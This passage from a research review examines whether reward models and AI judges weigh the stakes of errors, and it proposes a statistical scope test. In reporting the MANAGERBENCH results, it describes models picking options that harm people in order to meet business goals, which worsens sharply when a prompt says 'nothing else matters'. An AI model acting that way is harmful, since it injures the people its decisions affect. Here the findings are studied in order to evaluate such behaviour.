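Training on absolute ratings determines the offset as well as the gap, because it pulls each score towards a particular number. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect by training small models on 5,239 prompts with four rated answers each. One version learned the correct average rating for each prompt, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and a third learned only the differences within each prompt. The researchers then selected the top 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts.

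The version with correct averages selected answers rated 0.10 to 0.12 points higher, on the scale from 0 to 4, than those the other two versions selected. The version without averages was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3% at the larger model size). A developer who relied on a standard benchmark would have chosen the version that was worse at comparing answers across prompts.

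User reactions can also supply absolute labels. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted 186,000 responses from real conversations into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained reward models to predict the level. They report that the scores are more consistent across conversations than those of conventional reward models. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the larger version on HelpSteer, the answers it selected had an average helpfulness of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the six other reward models.

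*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two kinds of data by adding the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to ordinary preference pairs. The labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points across four model sizes. When a fourth benchmark is included, the labels slightly lowered the average for three of the four sizes. These benchmarks mostly test rankings within prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether the labels made scores comparable between prompts.

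All these labels depend on what annotators or users respond to. A user who is told the wrong dose may still be satisfied because the answer is clear and friendly. If raters give the careless answer 1 out of 4 whether it affects one patient or 1,000, a model trained on their ratings will correctly learn no difference between the two cases.

### Differences and errors that mean little

A score difference may not reflect any difference in quality, let alone in stakes. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so both are correct answers. A Skywork reward model gave Djokovic −1.3, Farah −19.3, and Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers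 would mean that about 66 million people prefer Djokovic for every one who prefers Farah.

Viswanathan and colleagues define a model's specificity as the chance that it treats equally good answers as tied. In the Wimbledon example, specificity was 25% for the Skywork model and 18.7% for ArmoRM, even after they counted small differences as ties. They also prove that a reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still give different scores to equally good answers. To fix this, they group similar scores into a few levels. This removes many false differences, but it could also remove a small, genuine response to stakes, as coarse scores from AI judges can.

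Standard tests of reward models wouldn't reveal a failure to weigh stakes either, because they measure ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which the preferred answer gets the highest score. On a test with 100 questions about fonts and 100 about doses, a reward model that misses only ten font questions and one that misses only ten dose questions both score 95%.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) also object to counting all errors alike, and propose measures that weight errors by how much they harm training. These measures usually predicted a language model's later performance better than ranking accuracy did, though the relationship could still be weak. But they define harm as slower progress in training, and by their analysis, a wrong reward for an answer the model hardly ever gives has a negligible effect. That error may still matter most to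 a hospital if the rare answer recommends a fatal dose for 1,000 patients.

### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have tested an ordinary reward model by varying only the stakes in the prompt while keeping the answers fixed. The results for chat models can't substitute for this test, because an ordinary reward model produces its scores differently and may have learned from quite different data.

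Three studies come close to testing this, because they changed the prompt and kept the answers the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored answers under the wrong prompts, which lowered the scores of their six main reward models by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. Rewording the correct prompt had little effect. For seven reward models, differences between three paraphrases accounted for only 1–5% of the variation in scores. Reward model scores therefore do depend on the prompt, at least on whether the answer belongs to it.

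By contrast, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the whole question generally changed the scores of worked solutions less than removing parts of the solution did. The two findings are compatible, because a worked solution often reveals a missing question but contradicts a wrong one. The careless dose answer never mentions the number of patients, so it neither reveals nor contradicts the number in the prompt.

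*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score the same one-word answers to two questions, one asking for the greatest thing ever and the other for the worst. In nine of the models, scores depended more on how positive a word was under the first question, and more on how negative it was under the second. But changing the question also changed which words were good answers, whereas the careless dose is equally wrong for one patient and for 1,000.

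A direct test would need only two prompts and one answer, or two answers to also check whether the gap between their scores grows. The result might not hold for another reward model. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained some of their small models with the same settings, the new versions agreed with the originals on only 81–85% of the rankings of answers to the same prompt, which the training data constrain. Score differences between prompts could vary even more from one training run to the next, because ordinary comparisons don't constrain them.

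## Do AI judges and deciding models tell serious cases from minor ones?

To have an AI judge take stakes into account, a developer can instruct it to grade how serious a mistake is. The number of different grades the judge uses partly determines whether they separate serious mistakes from minor ones.

The GPT-5 judge that used about 20 distinct scores comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, by Eddie Landesberg. The judge graded four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. It graded one answer at a time, from 0 to 100, and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 66.5% of the time. The reference scores Landesberg used as the standard of quality tied only 16.1% of the time, so most of the judge's ties were between answers with different reference scores.

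Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − average quality) / (quality of the best answer − average quality).

Suppose the four answers to a prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, and the best pick is 0.90. Over all prompts, the judge recovered 21.0% of the gap between a random pick and the best one, which in this example would mean picks that average only about 0.78.

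Such coarse scores could also hide a small response to stakes, but repeating the prompts can reveal it if the scores vary between runs. A judge that sometimes gives 30 and sometimes 35 might give 30 more often when the careless dose answer concerns 1,000 patients, which would lower its average over 50 runs.

Landesberg also found that 74% of the variation in the judge's scores lay between prompts and only 26% between answers to the same prompt. This split doesn't show whether the judge responds to stakes. A question about kidney failure and one about a party invitation differ in stakes, but prompts also differ in difficulty, length and topic. When a prompt is harder, all four answers are worse, and an even larger share of the variation in the reference scores (81%) lay between prompts. Length and topic can also shift every score for a prompt, as with a reward model's prompt offset. The 74%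 could come from a judge that ignored stakes or from one that responded strongly to them, and only a scope test can distinguish the two.

### What a direct comparison adds

The same GPT-5 judge did much better when it compared two answers than when it scored each one separately. Landesberg tested it both ways on 7,000 pairs of answers.

| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
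| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of the pairs, the judge gave both answers the same score when it rated them separately, although their reference scores differed. When it compared these answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, and 78.5% of its picks were right. The judge could therefore tell many of the answers apart, but its separate scores were too coarse to show it. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of direct comparison, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and stricter tests with four answers per prompt didn't always show a gain.

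A forced choice can also produce a winner when a judge's own scores barely differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer separately 50 times. The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its majority verdict, and the figure was above 20% for eight of the tasks. GPT-4o mini also favoured the answer it saw first in 21 of the tasks.

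Yagubyan found no significant overall difference between the two sets of scores. This is weak evidence that the answers were equally good, because the test would miss differences that favour one answer on some tasks and the other on the rest.

How close the answers were in quality can explain why the two studies' results differ. Yagubyan chose pairs of strong answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little difference to find. Landesberg's judge was right 66.3% of the time when the reference scores were close and 94.1% of the time when they were far apart. A direct comparison is therefore informative when the answers really differ, but otherwise close to a coin toss. Repeating the comparison helps to distinguish the two situations. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time.

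Both studies compared answers to the same prompt, so neither shows whether a judge can rank cases by their stakes.

### Do judges treat grave errors differently?

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends safety checks that include planting errors of known severity and seeing how judges treat them. It warns that a judge which confuses minor errors with life-threatening ones could do great harm and be hard to detect.

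Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the work of AI agents that look up results and order drugs in a simulated hospital record system. Each of the 416 faulty cases contained one error and had a correct original. Six open-weight models judged whether each case contained an error, seeing one case at a time.

Fixed rules assigned every error to one of four levels of potential harm. The lowest level covers errors with no plausible effect on the patient, and the highest covers permanent harm, the need for life-sustaining treatment, or death. A dose ten times too high is in the highest level, and a dose ten times too low is one level below.

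Since a judge that flags everything would catch every error, Ghafouri measured how much more often judges flagged a faulty case than its correct original:

Δ = P(flag | faulty) − P(flag | correct).

The table gives results for judges instructed to check each step. The Δ values are for errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged.

| What the judge saw | Δ | Gravest errors missed | Correct cases flagged |
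|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 21% | 54% |
| Answer and the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0% | 39% |
| Answer, actions and the hospital system's replies | 0.81 | 3% | 7% |
| All of these and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% | 6% |

The perfect record in the second row is weaker evidence that the judges can catch grave errors, because they also flagged 39% of the correct cases. The third row is better evidence, since the judges missed only 3% of grave errors and raised few false alarms. But that 3% is about two misses in 72 verdicts, because the six judges saw only 12 errors at the highest level. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses.

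Ghafouri's judges reported whether there was an error, what type it was and how confident they were, but not how much harm it could do. A judge that flagged a fatal overdose and a harmless slip in the same way would do as well on this test as one that rated the overdose as more serious.

A higher detection rate for grave errors would also be hard to interpret. Nine of the 12 gravest errors were overdoses, which may be easier to spot than other mistakes regardless of the harm they cause. The 18 dose errors allow a fairer comparison, because half multiply the dose by ten and half divide it by ten. No clinician reviewed the levels of harm. The levels also combine two dimensions of stakes, since the highest covers permanent harm and the next highest covers temporary harm. Every case concerns one patient, so the number of people affected never varies.

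### What counts as a severe error?

Other studies ask judges to grade severity, but not all of them define it the same way. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), AI judges grade English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. An error is minor if the reader would still understand the main meaning. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) separates minor from major errors in a similar way. It used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, made 9,000 judge calls, and labelled an error major only if at least two of the judges did.

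Under either definition, a missing "not" that reverses the main meaning of a text is a major error, whether the text is a sermon or a medicine leaflet. The severity doesn't depend on what readers do next or how many readers there are.

The judges in *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grade factual errors on a nine-level scale from 0 to 4 that describes how wrong an answer is. A wrong middle name in an otherwise correct answer scores 1, and a confident invention confined to one part of an answer scores 3.5. A misplaced decimal point in a dose might kill someone, but it could count as one wrong detail in a mostly correct answer, so a judge that followed the scale perfectly could give it a low severity grade.

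Judges also disagree with people about which errors are worse, even when nobody could come to harm. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed one character in Chinese descriptions of photographs to introduce an error in a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour. Twenty-five students and four language models scored the quality of each description from 0 to 100. In half of the trials, they saw a correct description instead of the photograph, and the table shows the average differences for those trials.

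| | Students | GPT-4o | Doubao | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost for wrong gender, compared with wrong clothing type | 34 | 17 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Points lost for wrong colour, compared with wrong age | 12 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −4 |

All four models agreed with the students that the wrong gender was worse than the wrong type of clothing, but scored the two errors closer together than the students did. The students also considered a wrong colour clearly worse than a wrong age, whereas none of the models showed a significant difference. Part of the gap may arise because the students rated dozens of descriptions in a row and could compare them, while the models rated each description in its own trial.

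Different judges may not agree on absolute scores at all. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a panel of AI judges for medical answers, cites a study by Nasser that measured agreement between language models with Krippendorff's alpha. Nasser found an alpha of about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A hospital therefore couldn't replace one judge with another and keep the same threshold for calling a pharmacist. But each model was consistent with itself, so a scope test that compares a judge's scores with its own earlier scores would still make sense.

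### How a harm rubric can hide scale

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) had an AI judge grade the harm that a model's answers to dangerous requests would enable. The judge used a rubric that describes each score. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Score | Wording of the rubric | Harms that might share this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "negligible/none/safe" | A refusal, or a harmless answer |
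| 2 | "petty reversible wrongdoing" | Dodging one bus fare, or a hundred |
| 3 | "a serious non-violent crime or harm to identifiable people" | Stealing one person's savings, or ten people's |
| 4 | "enables violence or large-scale harm" | An attack on one person, or a fraud against thousands |
| 5 | "catastrophic" | An epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or 100 million |

The wording covers all three dimensions of stakes. "Violence" refers to the size of the harm to each person, "reversible" to how long it lasts, and "large-scale" to how many people it affects. A judge that follows the rubric should therefore give more serious cases higher scores, at least when the cases fall into different categories.

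But the rubric doesn't define how much worse each category is than the one below it. The top category has no upper limit, so the two epidemics in the last row both score 5 even though they differ a thousandfold. Category 4 includes both severe harm to one person and lesser harm to many, so a score of 4 doesn't distinguish between them.

Khursheed and colleagues then count a request as harmful if its average rating over three answers is at least 3, so a stolen bank account and a catastrophe count equally. This is reasonable for their purpose of measuring how often further training makes a model break its rules, but the resulting rate can't show whether the harms became larger.

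The same judge could pass a scope test with one rubric and fail it with another. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) has a judge rate medical answers from 1 to 5. Advice that "could plausibly contribute to patient harm" scores 4, and advice with "a substantial risk of severe harm" scores 5. The wrong painkiller dose could already score 5 for one patient with failing kidneys, which would leave no higher score for 1,000 patients. Under Khursheed and colleagues' rubric, the same answer might score 3 for one patient and 4 for 1,000, because that rubric mentions large-scale harm.

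### When higher stakes should change nothing

Language models also make decisions themselves, and a decision that changes with the stakes can be a mistake. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) gave 12 models dilemmas from medicine, law, finance and national security and compared their decisions with professional codes of conduct. In one experiment, each dilemma had a low-stakes and a high-stakes version in separate prompts. Both versions fell on the same side of any threshold in the professional rule, so the right decision was the same.

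Three AI judges scored each decision as 1 if it matched the code, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it didn't. The deciding models averaged 83.4% in the low-stakes versions and 93.7% in the high-stakes ones. Naming the profession, or making the model the decision-maker instead of an adviser, changed the average by only about one percentage point.

A minority of the results produced most of this 10-point gap. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi divided the results into 144 combinations of model, profession and value (honesty, autonomy or confidentiality). The median difference between high and low stakes was close to zero, but 43 combinations had a difference of more than 20 points. The models did better with high stakes in 38 of those and worse in the other five.

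The medical dilemmas show why these differences are errors. Doctors have a duty to tell patients the truth, including about medical mistakes, and in these dilemmas the duty applied whether the consequences were minor or serious. Several models reliably told the patient the truth when the consequences were serious but often kept quiet when they seemed minor.

The codes let a doctor break confidentiality to prevent serious, foreseeable harm. Neither version of the dilemma met that threshold, so the doctor should have kept the patient's secret in both. Yet ten of the 12 models did worse in the high-stakes version.

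| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty with patients: Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8% | 100% |
| Honesty with patients: Command A | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| Patient confidentiality: Gemma 3 27B | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| Patient confidentiality: Command A | 96.2% | 53.8% |

As the stakes rose, Command A's score went up for honesty and down for confidentiality, apparently because it disclosed more in both kinds of case. If a benchmark reported only the average, the extra disclosure would look like better judgement in serious cases.

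We can write the confidentiality rule as a step. If s is the seriousness of the harm and s* is the threshold, the doctor should

disclose if s ≥ s*, and keep the secret if s < s*.

Below the threshold, a change in s should make no difference. Patients need to know in advance what their doctor will keep secret, and they can't if the doctor weighs every case afresh. This applies even if the case for breaking a confidence grows stronger as the harm grows, as someone defending the models might argue.

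The overall gap is similar whichever AI judge scores the decisions, ranging from 9.2 to 11.3 points. But the choice of judge matters for secrets that a security agency must protect. There, the three judges together gave the models 88.2% with high stakes and 9.9% with low stakes, while GPT-5.6 Luna alone gave 75.0% and 75.6%. No doctors, lawyers or other professionals checked the dilemmas. The study also compares only minor and serious consequences, so it can't show whether the models respond to the number of people affected or to how long a harm lasts.

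### Harm to people and harm to furniture

A model can avoid harm without distinguishing much between serious and trivial harm. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) put models in charge of organisations such as farms and banks. Each prompt offered one option that met the model's business goal but harmed people, and another that harmed nobody but did worse on the goal. In a control set, the first option instead damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

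The table shows how often some of the models passed up the harmful option. The figures for objects include refusals to choose.

| Model | When it would harm people | When it would damage objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 87% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best safety record but was almost as protective of furniture as of people. Its scores for the two differ by only 9 points, compared with about 41 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hospital would probably still prefer Sonnet 4 to a model that often harms people, but Sonnet 4's high safety score doesn't show that it responds to how much is at stake.

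The models recognized which option was worse. When Simhi and colleagues asked them to compare the harm of the two options on a seven-point scale, their ratings were broadly similar to people's. Qwen3 8B rated the harmful options as even worse than people did, but still chose them more than 90% of the time. Instructions also had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided human harm 56% of the time, but less than 1% of the time when told to achieve its goal because "nothing else matters".

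One of the study's two tests of severity compares kinds of harm that people rated as more or less harmful. Models avoided the more harmful kinds more often, but severity may not be the reason. People rated small injuries as the most harmful category and loneliness as the least, so a model that avoided physical harm regardless of severity would show the same pattern. The ranking of categories is also uncertain, because each of the 25 raters in the main survey judged only five scenarios for harm.

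The other test is closer to a scope test because it changes only the harm percentage, from 5% in one prompt to 15% in another. With the business benefit fixed at 50%, every model avoided harm more often when the harm percentage was higher. Models can therefore respond to the scale of harm across separate prompts, at least when they have to weigh it against a stated benefit.

The meaning of the percentage is less clear. Simhi and colleagues describe it as the share of people affected, but their instructions for writing the scenarios describe harm that occurs in that percentage of cases. A reader could take 15% to mean that 15 in every 100 workers will get hurt, or that there is a 15% chance that someone gets hurt. Expected harm triples either way, but the number of people affected changes only under the first reading. The study also never varies how long a harm lasts while keeping the rest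 of the scenario fixed.

### Bets with larger payoffs and added consequences

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, used gambles to measure how models respond to stakes. They offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results, then varied the sure amount to find the point at which a model switched, called the certainty equivalent. For a gamble that pays $5 or $15, a model that chooses only by average payoff switches at $10, and a more cautious one switches at less.

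The researchers then increased the average payoff from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched about 5% below the average for the smallest gamble and about 15% below it for the largest. Claude Sonnet 5 went from about 10% below the average to 24% below, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8% below. Two smaller or older models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the average throughout.

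It would be wrong to conclude that Qwen and Llama ignored the amounts, because their switching points rose in proportion to the payoff. For Opus 5, the switching point rose from roughly $9.50 to $8.5 million, so its scope elasticity is

ln(8,500,000/9.50) / ln(10,000,000/10) ≈ 0.99.

This is far higher than the elasticities of models' ratings and prices across separate prompts. But every prompt in this experiment contained both the gamble and a sure amount of similar size, so a model could choose between them without judging whether $10 million is a lot. Only the newer models' growing caution depends on the size of the stakes. That caution may be reasonable, since losing $5 million matters more to most people than losing $5.

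In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues replaced dollars with worthless tokens, then attached a consequence to them. More tokens would mean more money for a person, or more computing power or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour for an AI system. Eight of the nine models responded, nearly always by becoming more cautious. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 0.67 fewer guaranteed tokens in place of a gamble worth ten tokens on average when each token was worth $10 to a person than when tokens were worthless. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the consequences.

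This experiment shows that a consequence can affect a model's choice, but not that a larger consequence affects it more. The prompts about AI systems never state how much computing power or steering a token brings, and the money prompts always use the same exchange rate. The researchers changed who would benefit, but not how many people would be affected or how long the effects would last.

Mikaelson and colleagues also compared showing 11 sure amounts in one prompt with showing each in its own prompt. This moved Opus 5's switching point by about 1.5 tokens but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. They suggest that many newer models calculate the average payoff, which gives the same answer in either format. In Marks and Vollberg's study, by contrast, ratings of wins and losses depended heavily on whether the model saw one sum or several. A judge that rates the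 harm of a careless answer has no standard formula to apply, so its scores may also change with the format unless its instructions specify how to count the people at risk.

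## How can a reward model or judge be tested for scope?

A tester can check whether a judge takes the number of people at risk into account by changing only that number. Researchers have used most parts of the design proposed in this section separately, but nobody appears to have run the whole test.

### The proposed test

1. Write 40 scenarios in which people act on a faulty answer. They should come from different fields, such as medicine, food safety, banking and software.
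2. Make four versions of each scenario, with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people affected. The faulty answer and all the other words stay the same.
3. Tell the judge to rate from 0 to 10 how much harm would follow if people acted on the answer.
4. Send each of the 160 prompts in a fresh context, in random order, three times.

In the dose scenario, the sentence that changes could be "A national health service will use this dose for its next 10 patients with failing kidneys." Every version mentions the national health service, so the smallest number is less likely to suggest a single nurse at a bedside. The instructions include harm in the grading criteria because a judge that grades only accuracy can reasonably ignore the number.

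Carson notes that people generally don't "forget" earlier information when researchers ask them to. But the same model can rate each of the four versions without remembering the others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point about repeated answers to a single question.

The tester can therefore compare ratings within each scenario, which is far more precise than comparing unrelated prompts. In Wang's example, two models answer 164 programming questions. If the analysis ignores which question each score belongs to, a difference between the models must be about 11 percentage points to be significant. Comparing the scores question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

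### The regression and its power

The tester then fits

score = scenario effect + β log₁₀(N) + error,

where N is the number of people affected. The scenario effect gives each scenario its own baseline, so a poisoning can score higher than a banking error at every N without changing β. The slope β is the average change in the score when the number of people grows tenfold.

For a single scenario with scores s, the slope is

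b = (−3s₁₀ − s₁₀₀ + s₁₀₀₀ + 3s₁₀₀₀₀) / 10.

Scores of 4, 4, 5 and 5, for example, give a slope of 0.4. The estimate of β is the average of the 40 slopes.

Its precision depends on how far apart the values of log₁₀(N) are. They are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their squared distances from the average add up to 5 in each scenario, or 200 in all 40. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error is

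SE(β) = 1 / √200 ≈ 0.07.

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true slope must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.2 points per tenfold increase. That is only 0.6 points between 10 people and 10,000. The standard deviation of 1 point is an assumption and should be checked with a small pilot.

The same calculation limits what a tester can conclude from a flat result. If the estimated slope is 0.02, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.16, which rules out a slope of 0.2 but not one of 0.1.

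To judge whether a slope is large enough, the tester has to define the points on the scale. If each extra point means ten times as much harm, β is the scope elasticity, and a slope of 1 means that rated harm rises in proportion to the number of people. But the definition also gives the judge a reference that may make it more sensitive to scale, so the tester should run the test both with and without the definition.

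Even a perfect judge may not reach a slope of 1 on a limited scale. Suppose the correct ratings for a scenario are 8, 9, 10 and 11, but the scale stops at 10. The judge has to give the last version a 10, and the slope falls to 0.7. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) recommends calculating the same statistic for an error-free scorer, which would reveal this problem. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against checklists. A common reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it would have been a mistake to treat 0.52 as a measure of the judge.

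### Why more runs can't replace more scenarios

Running each prompt 100 times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to scenarios the tester didn't write. A judge might respond to the number of people affected by food poisoning but ignore the number affected by a banking error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example, with questions scored right or wrong, in which having a model answer each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

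For the scope test, let τ be the standard deviation of the true slopes across scenarios, w² the variance due to wording and r² the variance due to random sampling. With S scenarios and K runs per prompt,

SE(β) = √{[τ² + (w² + r²/K) / 5] / S}.

The next table assumes that τ is 0.3 and that w² and r² are both 0.5.

| Scenarios | Runs per prompt | Total ratings | Standard error of β |
|---|---|---|---|
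| 40 | 1 | 160 | 0.085 |
| 40 | 3 | 480 | 0.075 |
| 40 | 100 | 16,000 | 0.069 |
| 120 | 1 | 480 | 0.049 |

For the same 480 ratings, 120 scenarios give a much more precise estimate than 40 scenarios run three times each. Even with 16,000 ratings, the original 40 scenarios still give a less precise estimate than the 120. The estimate in the first row is less precise than the earlier figure of 0.07, which assumed the same slope in every scenario.

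Running each prompt a few times is still useful. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from sampling their answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because a single run can't separate sampling noise from other variation. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), a study that takes one answer per prompt may mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt.

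Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is a poor shortcut. Miller warns that it can change the model's behaviour and increase the differences between questions. In one of his true-or-false examples, removing the randomness triples the variance that repeating the questions cannot remove.

The tester also must not treat the 480 ratings as independent observations. On one reading test, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for questions that shared a passage. The tester can average the runs, calculate one slope per scenario and use the spread of those slopes to calculate the standard error.

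All of this concerns a single judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that more test items don't reduce the variation between judges. If judges' true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, using the average slope of five judges to estimate the average for judges in general gives a standard error of at least 0.2/√5 ≈ 0.09, however many scenarios they rate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes how to use a pilot to measure the variation from each source and project how many prompts, models and runs a full study needs.

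### Two answers for a reward model

An ordinary reward model needs a different version of the test, because its training doesn't determine the prompt offset. The tester writes a careful and a careless answer for each scenario, neither of which mentions the number of people, and calculates

gap(N) = r(x_N, careful) − r(x_N, careless),

where x_N is the prompt with N people. The regression is the same as before, with the gap in place of the score.

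Suppose the careful answer scores 2 and the careless one −1 when the mistake would affect 10 patients, and they score 5 and 2 when it would affect 10,000. Both scores rise by 3, so the gap between them stays at 3. Testing the careless answer alone would misleadingly suggest that the mistake becomes more acceptable as it affects more people.

The closest precedent comes from research on bias. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model to answer equally well when two prompts differed only in a person's race or gender. Rewards under the two prompts have no common scale, so they scored both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "she" and "he".

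Demir and colleagues also explain that style preferences don't cancel when they vary with the prompt. If a reward model prefers a warm tone under one prompt and a direct list under another, the gap between its scores for a warm answer and a direct one will change. A scope test is meant to measure this kind of change, but the cause may be style rather than the stakes. The reward model could favour formal answers under the prompt about 10,000 patients, and the careful answer may happen to be more formal.

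A third answer can check for this by giving the same careful advice in a more casual style. The two careful answers differ only in style, so the gap between them should stay the same as N grows. If that gap grows as fast as the main gap, style is the likelier explanation. *DynaCF* (2026) similarly edits the style of the preferred answer and measures how much the gap changes, but it never changes the prompt, so it can't show whether the gap depends on stakes.

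An ordinary reward model normally gives the same input the same score every time, so the tester should spend the extra runs on new scenarios and wordings. Reward scores have no natural unit, which makes the size of the slope hard to interpret, but the tester can compare it with the average gap. For example, a slope of 0.2 per tenfold increase in people would raise a gap of 2.0 for 10 people to 2.6 for 10,000, an increase of 30%.

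A flat gap with a narrow confidence interval would show that the reward model rewards a language model no more for avoiding the careless answer when 10,000 people depend on it than when ten do. The number could still affect the offset, so a flat gap wouldn't prove that the reward model failed to process it. And because the gap reflects how often annotators agree, a flat gap wouldn't prove that the training went wrong, and a growing gap wouldn't prove that annotators thought the harm was greater.

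### Controls

A slope can be flat or steep for reasons unrelated to stakes. Each control in the table tests for one of these reasons.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Ask in a separate prompt how many people the answer affects | The model misread the number |
| Keep 10 people affected and vary an irrelevant number from 10 to 10,000 | The model responds to any large number |
| Write each scenario in several ways | The result depends on one wording |
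| Show all four versions in one prompt | The model can't rank the cases even when it can compare them |
| Ask the judge to grade only spelling in the same prompts | Large numbers shift every grade, whatever it measures |
| Check that cases with 10 people score well below the maximum | The scale has no room for a higher rating |

The question about the number needs a separate prompt because asking it draws attention to the number. Gui and Toubia found a similar effect when they added a competing product's price to their shopping prompts. Simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competing product, although real shoppers often ignore such comparisons.

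The irrelevant number could be a document's reference number. It is worth including because a judge might respond to "10,000" wherever it appears. *Cash or Comfort?* found a similar pattern with gender. Stating the user's gender changed the price for every model except Llama, usually by about the same amount for men and women, so the mention of gender seemed to matter more than which gender it was.

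This control means the test needs more scenarios, because the tester now has to compare two slopes. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as for one slope, or 0.10. With 40 scenarios, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is then about 0.28. Bringing that back to 0.2 takes about 80 scenarios.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why the different wordings matter. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, so most of the apparent effect of gender may have been ordinary sensitivity to wording. They recommend comparing against paraphrases that change about as many words as the edit being tested. A signed slope is less vulnerable than a count of changed answers, because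 random changes in both directions tend to cancel, but it can still be biased if the larger numbers always come with graver language.

The tester should list all four versions in random order. To check whether the list format is causing a difference, the tester could add the condition from Marks and Vollberg that keeps earlier ratings in view, though they note that both conditions make the prompt longer.

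Their study also found an error in how the ratings were collected. The program took the last number in each response, but Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the program recorded a number from the explanation. In a scope test, that number could easily be the number of patients, which would create a steep but spurious slope. Asking for the rating in a fixed format and checking a sample of responses by hand would prevent this.

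For the spelling control, the tester has to decide in advance which grades should respond to stakes. Demir and colleagues similarly labelled their 2,582 pairs of prompts, 1,737 as cases where race or gender shouldn't affect the answer, 379 as cases where it should, and 466 as cases where either approach was reasonable. The last label would be useful for stakes too, since people can disagree about whether a helpfulness grade should depend on the number of people affected.

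### How long it lasts and how bad it is

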